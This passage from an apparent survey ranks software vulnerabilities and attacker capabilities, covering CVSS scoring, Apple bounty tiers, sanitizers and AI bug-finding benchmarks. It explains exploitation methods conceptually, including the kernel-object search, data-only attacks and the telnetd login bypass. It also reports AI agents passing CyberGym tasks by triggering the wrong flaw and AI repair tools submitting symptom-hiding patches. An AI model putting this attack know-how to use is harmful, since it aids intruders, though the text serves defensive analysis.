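Hawkes describes the result as a downgrade from "arbitrary read/write" to "sandboxed read/write". In its attacker model, the V8 team assumes that the attacker can already read and write everything inside the sandbox, and tries only to prevent corruption outside it. The OffensiveCon talk *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024) shows that a typical attack on Chrome now needs three bugs: one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox and one in Chrome's outer sandbox.

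The V8 sandbox limits what an attacker gains from a V8 flaw, but attackers can still escape it. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) corrupted data as V8's trusted code read it from the sandbox, and found 19 security bugs that let an attacker out. In June 2026, Esage listed the sandbox as on by default in Chrome 148, with known bypasses. Nebula Security's *How an Omitted Write Barrier in V8 Turns Into RCE in Chrome* (2026) describes a V8 flaw that the company's AI agent found in March 2026. The flaw did not get past the sandbox alone, so Nebula combined it with another, undisclosed flaw for its demonstration.

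So the rank of a V8 bug now depends on what else the attacker has. The bug stays in its old equivalence class for an attacker who also has a sandbox bypass, but is worth much less to anyone else. This difference doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, but a defender can't tell from the software whether the attacker has a bypass.

### Ranking the stepping stones in a kernel

*AlphaEXP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for boosts in the Linux kernel to find out which kernel objects to protect first. These objects are structured records in memory that hold the kernel's working data. There are thousands of types, and protecting all of them would be too slow.

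Wang and colleagues' program builds a map, with 358,383 entries, of the kernel's objects and the functions that read, write or call them. Given a bug, it searches for a sequence of ordinary requests to the kernel that would strengthen the bug's primitive. An object counts as sensitive if it helps in such a sequence. Starting from 84 bugs they had planted, they found 50 objects that help an attacker write to memory, 81 that help with reading it and 112 that help with executing code, with some objects in more than one group. The program also found sequences for 16 of 19 real vulnerabilities.

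They then sorted the objects into 12 levels of sensitivity, first by ease of use and then by effect. An object ranks higher on ease of use if it works in many areas of kernel memory, if the initial bug needs to overwrite only a little, and if it suits both bug types they studied, which were buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs (where a program keeps using memory it has released). For effect, writing ranks above execution, and execution ranks above reading. The top level contains two objects, which meet all three ease-of-use conditions and help with both writing and reading.

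Because ease comes first, some objects that help only with reading rank above one that helps with writing but works with only one type of bug. Manadhata and Wing handled the same trade-off by dividing damage by difficulty. Both rules turn a partial order into a ranking, but they can rank the same items differently.

Wang and colleagues rank writing first because it can often create the other two abilities, and execution above reading because execution, unlike reading, can complete an attack. This order assumes a particular goal, since what completes an attack depends on what the attacker wants. Their model requires the ability to read memory plus the ability to execute any code or write to any address, which is what an attacker needs for privilege escalation. An intruder who only wants an encryption key stored in kernel memory is finished after reading it.

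### 944 exploits, one of which runs code

*Practical Data-Only Attack Generation* (Johannesmeyer, Slowinska and colleagues, 2024) starts at a later stage of the attack. It assumes that the attacker can already write to a server's memory, but that strong defences stop them from diverting the program to instructions it would not normally run. It then examines how much they could still do by changing data alone.

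The tool Einstein looks for system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel in order to start another program, write to a file or send data over a network. All ordinary servers make such calls as they run, so the attacker only needs to change the data that goes into one, such as the name of the file. Einstein labels every byte that the attacker could have changed, runs the server's own test suite and follows the labelled bytes to see which reach a system call. When a labelled value reaches a call unaltered, Einstein replaces it and runs the server again to confirm that the exploit works.

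On nginx, a widely used web server, this produced 944 working exploits:

| What the attacker gains | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Run a chosen program | 1 |
| Write chosen content to a chosen file | 17 |
| Write chosen content only | 375 |
| Write to a chosen file only | 79 |
| Send chosen content to a chosen destination | 41 |
| Send chosen content only | 372 |
| Send to a chosen destination only | 59 |

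A defender who counted only code execution would have found one exploit in nginx instead of 944. Of the other 943, 471 involved writing (roughly, altering data) and 472 involved sending (roughly, leaking it). The totals are a poor measure of how common such weaknesses are because the tests ran only about half of nginx's code.

Some of the seven types dominate others. Running a chosen program is at least as good as any other type, assuming it runs with the server's permissions, and controlling both content and place is better than controlling only one. These two rules rank 10 of the 21 pairs. The ranking of the other 11, including every comparison between writing and sending, depends on the attacker's goal. Johannesmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that which exploit to build depends on the attacker's goals and the target, so they had Einstein generate generic exploits, such as ones that create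 a particular file or write a particular string.

### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

Because so few of these exploits run the attacker's own code, "exploit" needs a definition that doesn't mention code execution. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) provides one.

A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with a set of states and rules for moving between them. The actual program imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, which can be in vastly more states. A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a "weird state", one that corresponds to nothing in the intended machine. The program goes on applying its usual rules, and the attacker's inputs now work as instructions for a computer that nobody designed. Dullien calls this computer a weird machine. (The term is older; Bratus, in *Exploit Programming*, had already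 written of finding and programming weird machines inside targets.)

An exploit is a program that runs on the weird machine and violates a security property of the intended machine. A flaw is exploitable if such a program exists. A security property is a statement in the specification about what must always hold, so whether a flaw is exploitable depends on the specification.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so about 4.3 billion are possible. The security property is that nobody can obtain a secret with better odds than guessing, a chance of at most n in 4.3 billion after n messages. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and let the attacker pause the program at any point and flip any one bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

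One version keeps its entries in a linked list, where each entry contains the address of the next. Flipping a bit in one of these addresses makes the server read its entries out of alignment, so it treats a stored secret as a password. The attacker's next message makes the server overwrite the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the defender's secret.

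The other version keeps its entries in a plain array, so it has no stored addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that an attacker without the bit flip could match anything the flip achieves by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. The flip therefore helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra guesses would, and together those guesses have about a two-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

The two servers do the same job, and the attacker has the same primitive against both, but it breaks one and is almost worthless against the other. A primitive therefore can't be ranked without considering the program it acts on. The attack on the linked list also steals key material without making the server run any instructions out of their intended order, so code execution is not necessary for stealing keys.

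Dullien's definition does not depend on the attacker's particular aims, but someone still has to specify what the owner wants the system to protect. If the owner did not mind who read the secrets, the same sequence of messages would violate no security property and would not be an exploit.

### The resulting partial order

Suppose Harbour Hotels' server restores a clean copy of its software at every restart, so even an attacker with administrator access needs a further flaw to make changes last. Only administrators can open the file containing the backup password. In the diagram, each capability dominates every capability reached by following the lines down from it. All the capabilities except the persistent ones and the password last only until the next restart.

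```
              persistent administrator control
                 /                        \
     administrator control      persistent user-level execution
        /             \               /
  read any file      user-level execution
        |                     |
  backup password      sandboxed execution
```

The lines settle 14 of the 21 pairs. The remaining seven fall into three groups:

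| Pairs without a technical order | Aim that favours the left side | Aim that favours the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed, user-level or persistent user-level execution / read any file | Use the server's processor | Copy the payroll |
| Sandboxed, user-level or persistent user-level execution / backup password | Use the server's processor | Copy the guest list |
| Administrator control / persistent user-level execution | Copy every file tonight | Use the processor for months |

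The gaps differ between attackers. The intruder in the invented attack had a kernel flaw that turned sandboxed execution into administrator control. For anyone with such a flaw, all three forms of execution in the first row lead to administrator control, and therefore to the files and the password. Persistent user-level execution also ranks above administrator control that ends at the next restart. For such an attacker, all 21 pairs have an order, although some are ties. The more conversions an attacker can perform, the less the attacker's aim affects the ranking, but a defender seldom knows which conversions those are.

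Organisations that publish ratings have to rank pairs of capabilities that the diagram leaves unranked, such as reading files and executing code inside a sandbox. Chromium rates a bug that lets a web page read any file on the user's computer as Critical, the same rating as code execution outside the sandbox and one level above code execution inside it. That is a reasonable judgement about what browser users have to lose.

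## Severity scores and bounty prices that rank by capability

Chromium's ratings cover one browser project. The closest thing to a common scale for all software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws publish another kind of ranking, in dollars. Neither ranking depends on what a particular attacker wants, but both contain assumptions about attackers.

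### How CVSS turns losses into a number

In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four are about how easy it is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack needs special preparation, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user has to do something. Three are about the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last is about whether the damage crosses a security boundary. No question is specifically about code execution or persistence, so they affect the score only through the losses they cause.

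If the damage stays within the boundary, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the base score as follows:

```
Impact         = 6.42 × [1 − (1−C)(1−I)(1−A)]
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Base score     = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal
```

The score is capped at 10, and is 0 if there is no impact. C, I and A stand for the three losses, and each is 0.56 if the loss is High, 0.22 if it is Low and 0 if there is none. The other letters stand for the four questions about ease. AV (attack vector), for example, is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for one that requires touching the machine.

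Suppose Harbour Hotels' server has three flaws that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account or a user's help. One lets an attacker read every file, another alter every file, and the third freeze the server. Each has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 and an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to a score of 7.5. A flaw that allows any two of these attacks has an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44²) = 5.18 and scores 9.1. A flaw that allows all three has an impact of 5.87 and scores 9.8.

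FIRST's experts sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels, and hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that reproduced the sorting. They could not find one that matched it exactly. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) points out that the specification gives no reason for the constants or the equation's form. The expression in square brackets has the same form as the chance that at least one of three independent events happens, so one could read 0.56 as the share of attackers who have a use for a given loss. Impact would then be an average over goals, though nobody derived the equation that way.

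To test the result, Mell and colleagues asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare pairs drawn from 66 types of flaw, which account for 90% of the flaws in the US database. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined judgement. The equation therefore summarises its maintainers' views well, but this is not evidence that attackers would agree with them or that the scores predict real attacks.

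### Version 4.0

FIRST dropped the equation in version 4.0. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), FIRST's experts grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 classes of similar severity and ranked the classes by comparing examples. The most severe flaws in each class get its top score, and the others score slightly less.

| What a remote flaw allows | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
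|---|---|---|
| Only reading everything | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Only altering everything | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Only stopping the service | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Two of the three | 9.1 | depends on which two |
| All three | 9.8 | 9.3 |

Published scores match these figures. IT Weapons' *AutomationDirect Productivity PLCs* lists a flaw in industrial controllers that affects only availability, with scores of 7.5 and 8.7. An entry in the *Mend.io Vulnerability Database* lists a flaw that causes all three losses, with scores of 9.8 and 9.3. In version 4.0, each of the three losses gets the same score when it occurs alone, because each lies three steps below the top of the same class. One can check this in *CVSS::v4*, a program that implements the rules.

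The kind of loss has little effect on a severity score, as a mistake in one advisory shows. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described a flaw in industrial software from the company mySCADA that let an attacker retrieve any file, which is a loss of confidentiality. The two published scores, 7.5 and 8.7, were instead based on a loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality. Correcting the mistake would not change either score.

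Version 4.0 does distinguish between pairs of losses. A flaw that lets an attacker both read and alter everything is in the top impact class, whether or not the attacker can also stop the service. A flaw that lets an attacker stop the service and either read or alter everything, but not both, is in the class below, along with flaws that allow only one of the three. FIRST's experts evidently thought that being able to stop a service adds little for an attacker who can already read and change everything in it.

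Code execution scores high under both versions because it usually causes all three losses. *CVE-2025-24480* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.3 to a flaw that could let a remote attacker run commands as a highly privileged user. FIRST normally rates the loss of confidentiality as High only when a flaw discloses everything in a system, but it also allows that rating for a small disclosure with serious consequences, and gives an administrator's password and a web server's private encryption keys as examples.

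### The attacker that CVSS assumes

FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and knows a lot about the target, including its general configuration and default defences, and to score the "reasonable worst-case impact" across the places where people use the software. In version 4.0, the calculation treats the flaw as already under attack and any loss as potentially catastrophic for the owner, unless a customer enters other information. NVD publishes only base scores, so customers have to enter that information themselves.

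This worst case covers skill and circumstances but not goals. Covering goals too would require an estimate of what success is worth to each attacker, as it did for the water company. An optional CVSS 4.0 entry called Value Density, which FIRST excluded from the score, comes close to such an estimate. It records how many resources an attacker gains from one successful attack, so it is low for one person's email program and high for a central email server.

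The score does include an estimate of how many attackers there are. FIRST rates remote flaws as more severe because more people can reach a machine over a network than can physically access it. In version 3.1, a flaw that gives complete control to someone holding the device scores 6.8, while one that only lets someone freeze it over the internet scores 7.5. A thief with a stolen laptop would much prefer the flaw with the lower score. The ranking makes sense for a company concerned with all possible attackers, most of whom will never have physical access to its machines.

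### What Apple pays for

Apple sets its rewards by where an attack starts and how far it gets. These are the maximum rewards in its main table:

| The attacker starts with | The attacker reaches | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious web page | Code execution in the web content process | $10,000 |
| A malicious web page | User-level control outside that process's sandbox | $300,000 |
| A malicious web page | The kernel | $1,000,000 |
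| A malicious app | Sensitive user data | $100,000 |
| A malicious app | The kernel | $500,000 |
| A network attack, no user action | User-level control | $350,000 |
| A network attack, no user action | The kernel | $2,000,000 |
| A network attack, with user action | The kernel | $1,000,000 |
| A radio signal from nearby | The main processor | $1,000,000 |
| A locked device in hand | Sensitive user data | $500,000 |

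The web content process is the sandboxed part of Safari that handles web pages, like Chrome's renderer. Dominance explains the order of the three web-page rewards, because an attacker who controls the kernel can do what the other two attackers can and more. But it doesn't explain why the reward grows 30-fold for escaping the sandbox and only about threefold again for reaching the kernel, since rewards of $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000 would follow the same order.

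Apple explained the large first step when it announced the new rewards in 2025. Because browser engines are so complex, Apple relies on isolating them and pays less for an exploit that stays inside the sandbox. This judgement is about software and would hold whatever the attacker wanted. Chromium judged much the same capability differently, rating code execution inside its sandbox only one level below the top.

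Other bounty prices do depend on a view of who the attackers are. Apple reports that the only system-level iPhone attacks it has observed in use come from mercenary spyware. These attacks are chains of exploits that cost millions of dollars to develop, have historically been associated with governments, and target very few people. Apple reserves its top awards for chains that could achieve similar goals. It also doubles the reward for bypassing Lockdown Mode's protections, an optional set for people who may be targets of such spyware.

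In the same announcement, Apple raised the maximum reward for a remote attack that needs one click from $250,000 to $1 million, and for one that needs no click from $1 million to $2 million. The no-click maximum was four times the one-click maximum and is now twice as large. Dominance ranks the no-click attack first in both lists but doesn't determine the ratio. Apple explained the changes partly by what it sees in real attacks, and said it was reducing rewards for routes that real attackers seldom use. But it also quadrupled the maximum for an attack carried out purely by radio from nearby without user action, from $250,000 to $1 million, though it has never observed a real one.

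A bounty also has to pay for the researcher's work, so a high price can mean that a capability is useful to an attacker, hard to obtain, or both. Apple offers $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on downloaded programs, partly because nobody has ever reported one and Apple wants more people to try.

### Target Flags

Apple ties many of these payments to Target Flags, which are tests built into its operating systems. As Apple describes it, the system chooses random numbers each time it starts and stores them where any program can read them. A researcher then makes the flawed program use one of these numbers in a way that proves a particular level of control:

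- For register control, the program crashes with the chosen number in one of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on.
- For arbitrary reading or writing, the program tries to read from or write to an address given by the number.
- For code execution, the program tries to jump to that address, as if its next instruction were there.

The crash report shows the number and what the program was doing with it. An accidental crash is very unlikely to contain the right number. The kernel has its own set of numbers, so a researcher cannot pass off control of an ordinary program as control of the kernel. For register control, Apple pays the full reward only if the researcher controls all 64 bits of the number, and part of the reward for control of more than 32 bits.

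This checks capability, so the result is the same whether the researcher imagines a spy or a vandal. The test for code execution shows only that the attacker can choose where the program goes next, because the program crashes at the jump, before it runs any code there. People at Apple also judge whether the crash is plausibly exploitable in a real attack, and Apple pays only if it is. It generally rejects some kinds of crash even when the attacker controls values in the registers.

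Another flag covers the database where a Mac records which apps may see the user's photos and other private data. Apple added a harmless entry to it, and a researcher who changes that entry proves that they can alter the database. Apple pays $5,000 for this, or $10,000 if the attack also escapes an app's sandbox. A researcher who obtains protected data, such as photos, without using the flag gets $1,000. Apple thus pays more for the ability to change permissions than for the theft of data. This fits dominance if the attacker can use the altered permissions to reach the same photos.

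### When data is worth more than code execution

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system of servers for AI requests that a user's own device can't handle. Apple lists separate rewards for attacks on it:

| The attacker's position | Code execution | Access to a user's request data |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Privileged position on the network | $100,000 | $150,000 |

For a remote attacker, code execution is worth four times as much as the data, but for an attacker with a privileged network position, it is worth two-thirds as much.

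The two kinds of code execution differ slightly. The remote award requires running unsigned code "with arbitrary entitlements", or whatever permissions the attacker chooses. The other requires only running code that has not passed the servers' attestation, a check of which software they are running. If such code could always read users' requests, running it would dominate access to the data, and paying less for it would make no sense as a ranking of capabilities. If it could not, neither capability would dominate the other, and Apple would have to decide which it cared about more. Apple does not explain the reversal, but the second possibility fits a service whose main selling point is that nobody else can see what users ask.

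### AttackerKB's direct question

The security company Rapid7 took another approach with AttackerKB, a public website where security professionals rate flaws by how useful they would be to attackers. The project was started by Rapid7's Metasploit team, which makes a widely used toolkit for testing defences with real exploits. Rapid7 wanted to collect what experienced hackers know about why some exploitable flaws are not worth exploiting. It suggested recording traits such as whether a flaw allows code execution without a login and whether it is hard to patch. It also suggested recording whether valuable targets are likely to run the software, which a technical ranking of capabilities would omit.

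AttackerKB users give each flaw one rating for its value to an attacker and another for how easy it is to exploit in real environments. The site asks them to justify the value rating by explaining what an attacker could do or access, and other users vote on how good the explanation is. The combined ratings appear at the top of each flaw's page. Unlike researchers who capture a Target Flag, the raters don't have to prove their claims. They are also volunteers, who may know some kinds of attack much better than others.

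Even this direct question assumes something about the attacker's goal, because AttackerKB defines attacker value partly as the likelihood that an attacker could use the flaw to "access valuable data, network, or computing resources". A flaw that only freezes Harbour Hotels' server gives no such access, so a rater following that definition would rank it near the bottom, while CVSS gives it the same score as a flaw that exposes every file.

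### How much of the order dominance settles

CVSS 3.1 is consistent with dominance, meaning that a flaw at least as bad as another on all eight questions never gets a lower base score. But the eight questions have 2,592 possible sets of answers, and dominance orders only about 10% of the roughly 3.36 million pairs of sets. In the other 90%, the order depends on numbers that the mathematicians fitted to the experts' opinions. Real flaws fall mostly into a small number of these sets, so the share may be different among the pairs that defenders actually compare.

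Apple's table has similar gaps between its starting points. Taking user-level control of a phone over the network and reading the data on a locked phone require different kinds of access and give different abilities, so neither dominates the other. Apple pays up to $150,000 more for the locked-phone attack. CVSS 3.1 scores a flaw that only exposes data at 4.6 if the attacker must be holding the device, and at 7.5 if the attacker can exploit it over the internet.

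## Crashes and sanitizers as signals that need no attacker

CVSS scores and bounty prices apply to flaws that somebody has already found and described. A program that searches for flaws needs an oracle, an automatic test for whether a run of the software produced the kind of fault being sought, and the simplest oracle checks whether the software crashed.

Crashes are the usual oracle in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many random or slightly altered inputs. Modern fuzzers usually record which parts of the program each input reaches, and further alter the inputs that reach new parts. A fuzzer needs no information about attackers, or even about what the program is for. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has fuzzed open-source software since 2016, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects, according to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

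However, many memory errors don't cause a crash. One of the bugs at Harbour Hotels added a few stray bytes to each resized photo because the program read past the end of a block of memory. An operating system normally stops a program only when it touches memory it isn't allowed to access, and the bytes just past a block usually belong to the same program. The read therefore succeeds, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes misses the bug.

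Testers use sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds into a program. If the program performs a forbidden operation, the sanitizer stops it and reports an error.

### How AddressSanitizer catches a bad read

Google's AddressSanitizer, described in *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012), is the best-known sanitizer. It keeps a record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may currently use. One shadow byte is enough to describe each group of eight program bytes, because blocks of memory start at addresses divisible by eight and so the usable bytes in a group always come first. The shadow byte is 0 if the program may use all eight bytes, a number k from 1 to 7 if it may use only the first k, and negative if it may use none. Different negative values distinguish, for example, memory the program has released from memory it never had.

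AddressSanitizer also changes how the program allocates and frees memory. It surrounds each block with "redzones", strips of at least 32 bytes that it marks as forbidden. When the program frees a block, AddressSanitizer marks the whole block as forbidden and holds it in a queue before letting the program reuse it. If the program tries to use a block that is still in the queue, it accesses forbidden memory.

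Before each read or write, the added code runs this check:

```
shadow address = (address / 8, rounded down) + offset
k              = the value stored at the shadow address
if k ≠ 0 and (address mod 8) + size > k:
    report the error and stop
```

The size is the number of bytes the program is about to read or write, and "address mod 8" is the remainder after dividing the address by 8. The offset is a constant, typically 2 to the power of 44 on a 64-bit system, that keeps the shadow memory away from the program's own data.

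Suppose the resizing program asks for 20 bytes and receives the block from address 1000 to 1019. With an unrealistically small offset of 5000, the shadow memory looks like this:

| Program bytes | Shadow address | Value | Bytes the program may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 992–999 | 5124 | negative | none (redzone) |
| 1000–1007 | 5125 | 0 | all eight |
| 1008–1015 | 5126 | 0 | all eight |
| 1016–1023 | 5127 | 4 | the first four |
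| 1024–1031 | 5128 | negative | none (redzone) |

The program now copies 24 bytes from this block, one at a time, into the image it sends back. At address 1019, k is 4 and the remainder is 3, and 3 + 1 is not greater than 4, so the program continues. At address 1020, the remainder is 4, and 4 + 1 is greater than 4, so AddressSanitizer stops the program before it reads the byte. AddressSanitizer reports the kind of error and the sequence of function calls that led to it. Without the check, the program would have sent four stray bytes to the attacker.

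AddressSanitizer's checks slowed programs by 73% on average in the original tests. The documentation for LLVM, a compiler project that includes the tool, now says programs typically run about half as fast with it. Developers therefore use it mainly for testing.

The tool misses some errors. If a program has a block of 100 bytes and writes to position 500, the write may jump over the redzone and land in another valid block. The tool can also miss the use of a released block if the program has since released enough other memory to push the block out of the queue.

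### Why the rule doesn't depend on the attacker

AddressSanitizer enforces an approximate version of memory safety, the rule that a program may read or write only inside objects that exist at that moment. The rule comes from the C and C++ standards, which don't define the behavior of a program that breaks it, so a correct program never needs to. The resizing program breaks the rule when it handles the oversized photo, regardless of who sent the photo or whether they meant any harm.

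Dullien's definition of an exploit requires someone to specify what a program must never allow. Memory safety is a rule of this kind that applies to every C program, so nobody at Harbour Hotels has to write it down. A few pieces of low-level code deliberately read memory in ways the rule forbids. Developers can exempt such code from the checks, but Serebryany and colleagues needed to do so only once in all of Chromium.

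That generality makes the signal easy to automate, but it doesn't rank flaws. The rule is either broken or not, and a stray one-byte read and a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine both break it.

### Crashes as evidence for AI bug-finders

Language models have made a mechanical test more necessary, because they can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI systems can do, mentions that software maintainers have received large numbers of invalid reports. An input that crashes the program is much easier to check than a written argument.

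CyberGym tests whether AI agents can produce such inputs for 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. In the main version of the test, the agent receives a description of a flaw and the source code from before the repair. It succeeds if its input triggers a sanitizer crash in the old version but not in the repaired one. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported success rates of about 20% for the best agents. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has since passed 85.3% of the tasks.

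Comparing the two versions is meant to show that the agent triggered the flaw in the description. Ding and Wu examined GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes and judged that 89 had triggered a different flaw. In one task, the description concerned the code that reads one kind of table in a font file, but the model's input crashed the code for another font format. The input passed because the repaired version happened to fix both flaws. Counting only passes that triggered the described flaw lowers the score to 78.8%. Ding and Wu relied partly on a language model for these judgements, so this figure is uncertain.

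The comparison can also reject an input that triggers the right flaw. Ding and Wu concluded that 217 of the "repaired" versions still contained some or all of the original flaw. In those tasks, such an input may crash both versions and fail the test.

For a benchmark these are real defects, but they matter less to a defender, who would want to know about the other font bug as well. Some of the 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues report came from inputs meant to trigger something else. A sanitizer report is good evidence that a program contains a memory error, but weaker evidence of which one.

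The US defence research agency DARPA used the same kind of evidence in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest between systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Contestants submitted "proofs of vulnerability", which *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines as inputs that trigger abnormal execution, such as a crash. A proof earned up to two points and a repair up to six. The organisers based these values on how much work each would save the software's developers, so the scoring needed no estimate of what a flaw was worth to an attacker.

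Seven systems reached the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

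The contest showed that detecting a flaw can depend on the choice of oracle. One planted flaw, in a video decoder, was a signed integer overflow, which happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space set aside for it. AddressSanitizer checks memory accesses rather than arithmetic, so finding this flaw required a different sanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only one handled the flaw correctly. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that replayed each input once threw away valid proofs.

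A crash's disappearance is also poor evidence that the flaw was fixed. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI repair tools, and experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches only hid the symptom, for instance by limiting a loop's repetitions instead of fixing the mistake that made it endless.

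### The cost of getting a crash

Checking a crash takes much less work than producing one. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a local verification server. An agent submits an input, and the server replays it in a copy of the program built with a sanitizer. The score is the number of distinct crash signatures, a rough count of distinct flaws.

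In an analysis of 300 runs by one model, verifying a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as thinking of it. Verification includes tracing how data moves through the program, building an input and running it. On average, the agents suspected 32 flaws per run and began to verify 24 of them. They abandoned 63% of these attempts.

An agent whose input causes no crash can't tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the input is wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used this as a defence by adding code that looks vulnerable but that no input can reach. In one version, the program runs the vulnerable-looking code only if the square of a number from the input leaves a particular remainder when divided by a large number N.

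As a small example, suppose the square has to leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Because 21 is a multiple of 3, the square would also leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. But squares only leave 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so no input works. The defender knows this because they chose the factors 3 and 7. If the factors are huge primes, nobody else has a known practical way to work it out.

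With five such decoys in each project, five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws on the same budget. In one case, a model suspected that a piece of code was a decoy but still submitted five inputs for it. The sanitizer worked correctly throughout, but a crash can only confirm that a memory error exists, and no number of inputs that fail to cause a crash can rule one out.

### Anthropic's search for memory errors

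*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search important software for unknown flaws. The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. Firefox had earlier received 112 reports of bugs found with a previous Anthropic model, and all were genuine. In FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, the team used AddressSanitizer to confirm bugs, and as of April 2026 they had seen no false positives.

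One of the FFmpeg flaws had survived 16 years of fuzzing and human review. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mark parts that belong to no slice. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 of them contains a real slice with that number. FFmpeg then treats an empty neighbour as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. A sanitizer would have detected that write whenever it happened, but no fuzzer had produced such a frame.

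With no false positives, every reported memory error was real, but some may still have been unimportant. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes. To remove trivial findings, they gave each report to another copy of the model and asked whether the bug was "real and interesting". A sanitizer can show that a bug is real, but whether it is interesting depends on how many people it affects and what an attacker could do with it.

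A sanitizer's report can also understate a flaw, because it describes the first forbidden access rather than the most harmful one. In 2024, a fuzzer found an error in the part of the Linux kernel that stores lists of network addresses. The kernel's version of AddressSanitizer reported it as a forbidden read. But the kernel then wrote to the same wrong location, which let an attacker change individual bits of kernel memory. Anyone who ranks writes above reads, as *AlphaEXP* does, would have ranked this flaw too low based on the report.

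### Flaws that break no memory rule

Carlini and colleagues also found many logic flaws, which are gaps between what a program does and what its specification or security rules require. Some let people log in without a password, and others let a stranger become an administrator. In another case, the Linux kernel was designed to expose one of its memory addresses, which helps an attacker get past address-space layout randomization.

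In these cases, the program does nothing that is forbidden to programs in general. A fuzzer therefore has nothing to detect, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect way of validating findings. Their model can often infer what the code is meant to do, for example that a login function should admit only authorised users, but this is a judgement about the purpose of one piece of code and can be mistaken.

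Logic flaws can be as serious as any memory error. In early 2026, a vulnerability called CVE-2026-24061 became public in GNU InetUtils' telnetd, a program that lets people log in to a computer over a network. Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, explain how it worked:

1. The person connecting can send a value for USER, a setting that normally holds the name of an account.
2. telnetd passes this value to a separate program, login, which asks for the password.
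3. telnetd doesn't check whether the value is really a name, so an attacker can send text that login interprets as an instruction to skip the password.
4. The attacker is then logged in as root.

The flaw exposed more than 212,000 devices on the internet, and CISA lists it among the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It gives an unauthenticated attacker the highest privilege on the system, so it belongs near the top of any ranking by capability. But the attacker's text stays inside the memory set aside for it, so AddressSanitizer would not detect the flaw, and a ranking built only from sanitizer crashes would omit it.

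### Detectors for other kinds of flaw

Researchers have extended the method by writing oracles for particular kinds of flaw. Command injection is one of the easier flaws to write an oracle for because it has a visible effect. It occurs when a program inserts outside text into a command and part of that text runs as a separate command. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) gives the example of a JavaScript package that checks whether computers on a network respond. The package inserts an unchecked address into a command line, so an attacker can add a second command after the address.

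The tool looks for places where outside text could reach a function on a list of dangerous ones, such as the function that runs system commands. An AI agent then writes an exploit, and a simple oracle checks for a side effect that only a successful attack would cause, such as a new file created by the added command. The tool also covers path traversal, in which an attacker changes a file name to reach a folder that should be off limits. It confirmed 84% of the flaws in public benchmarks, compared with less than 22% for earlier tools, and produced working exploits for 36 of 260 recently released packages.

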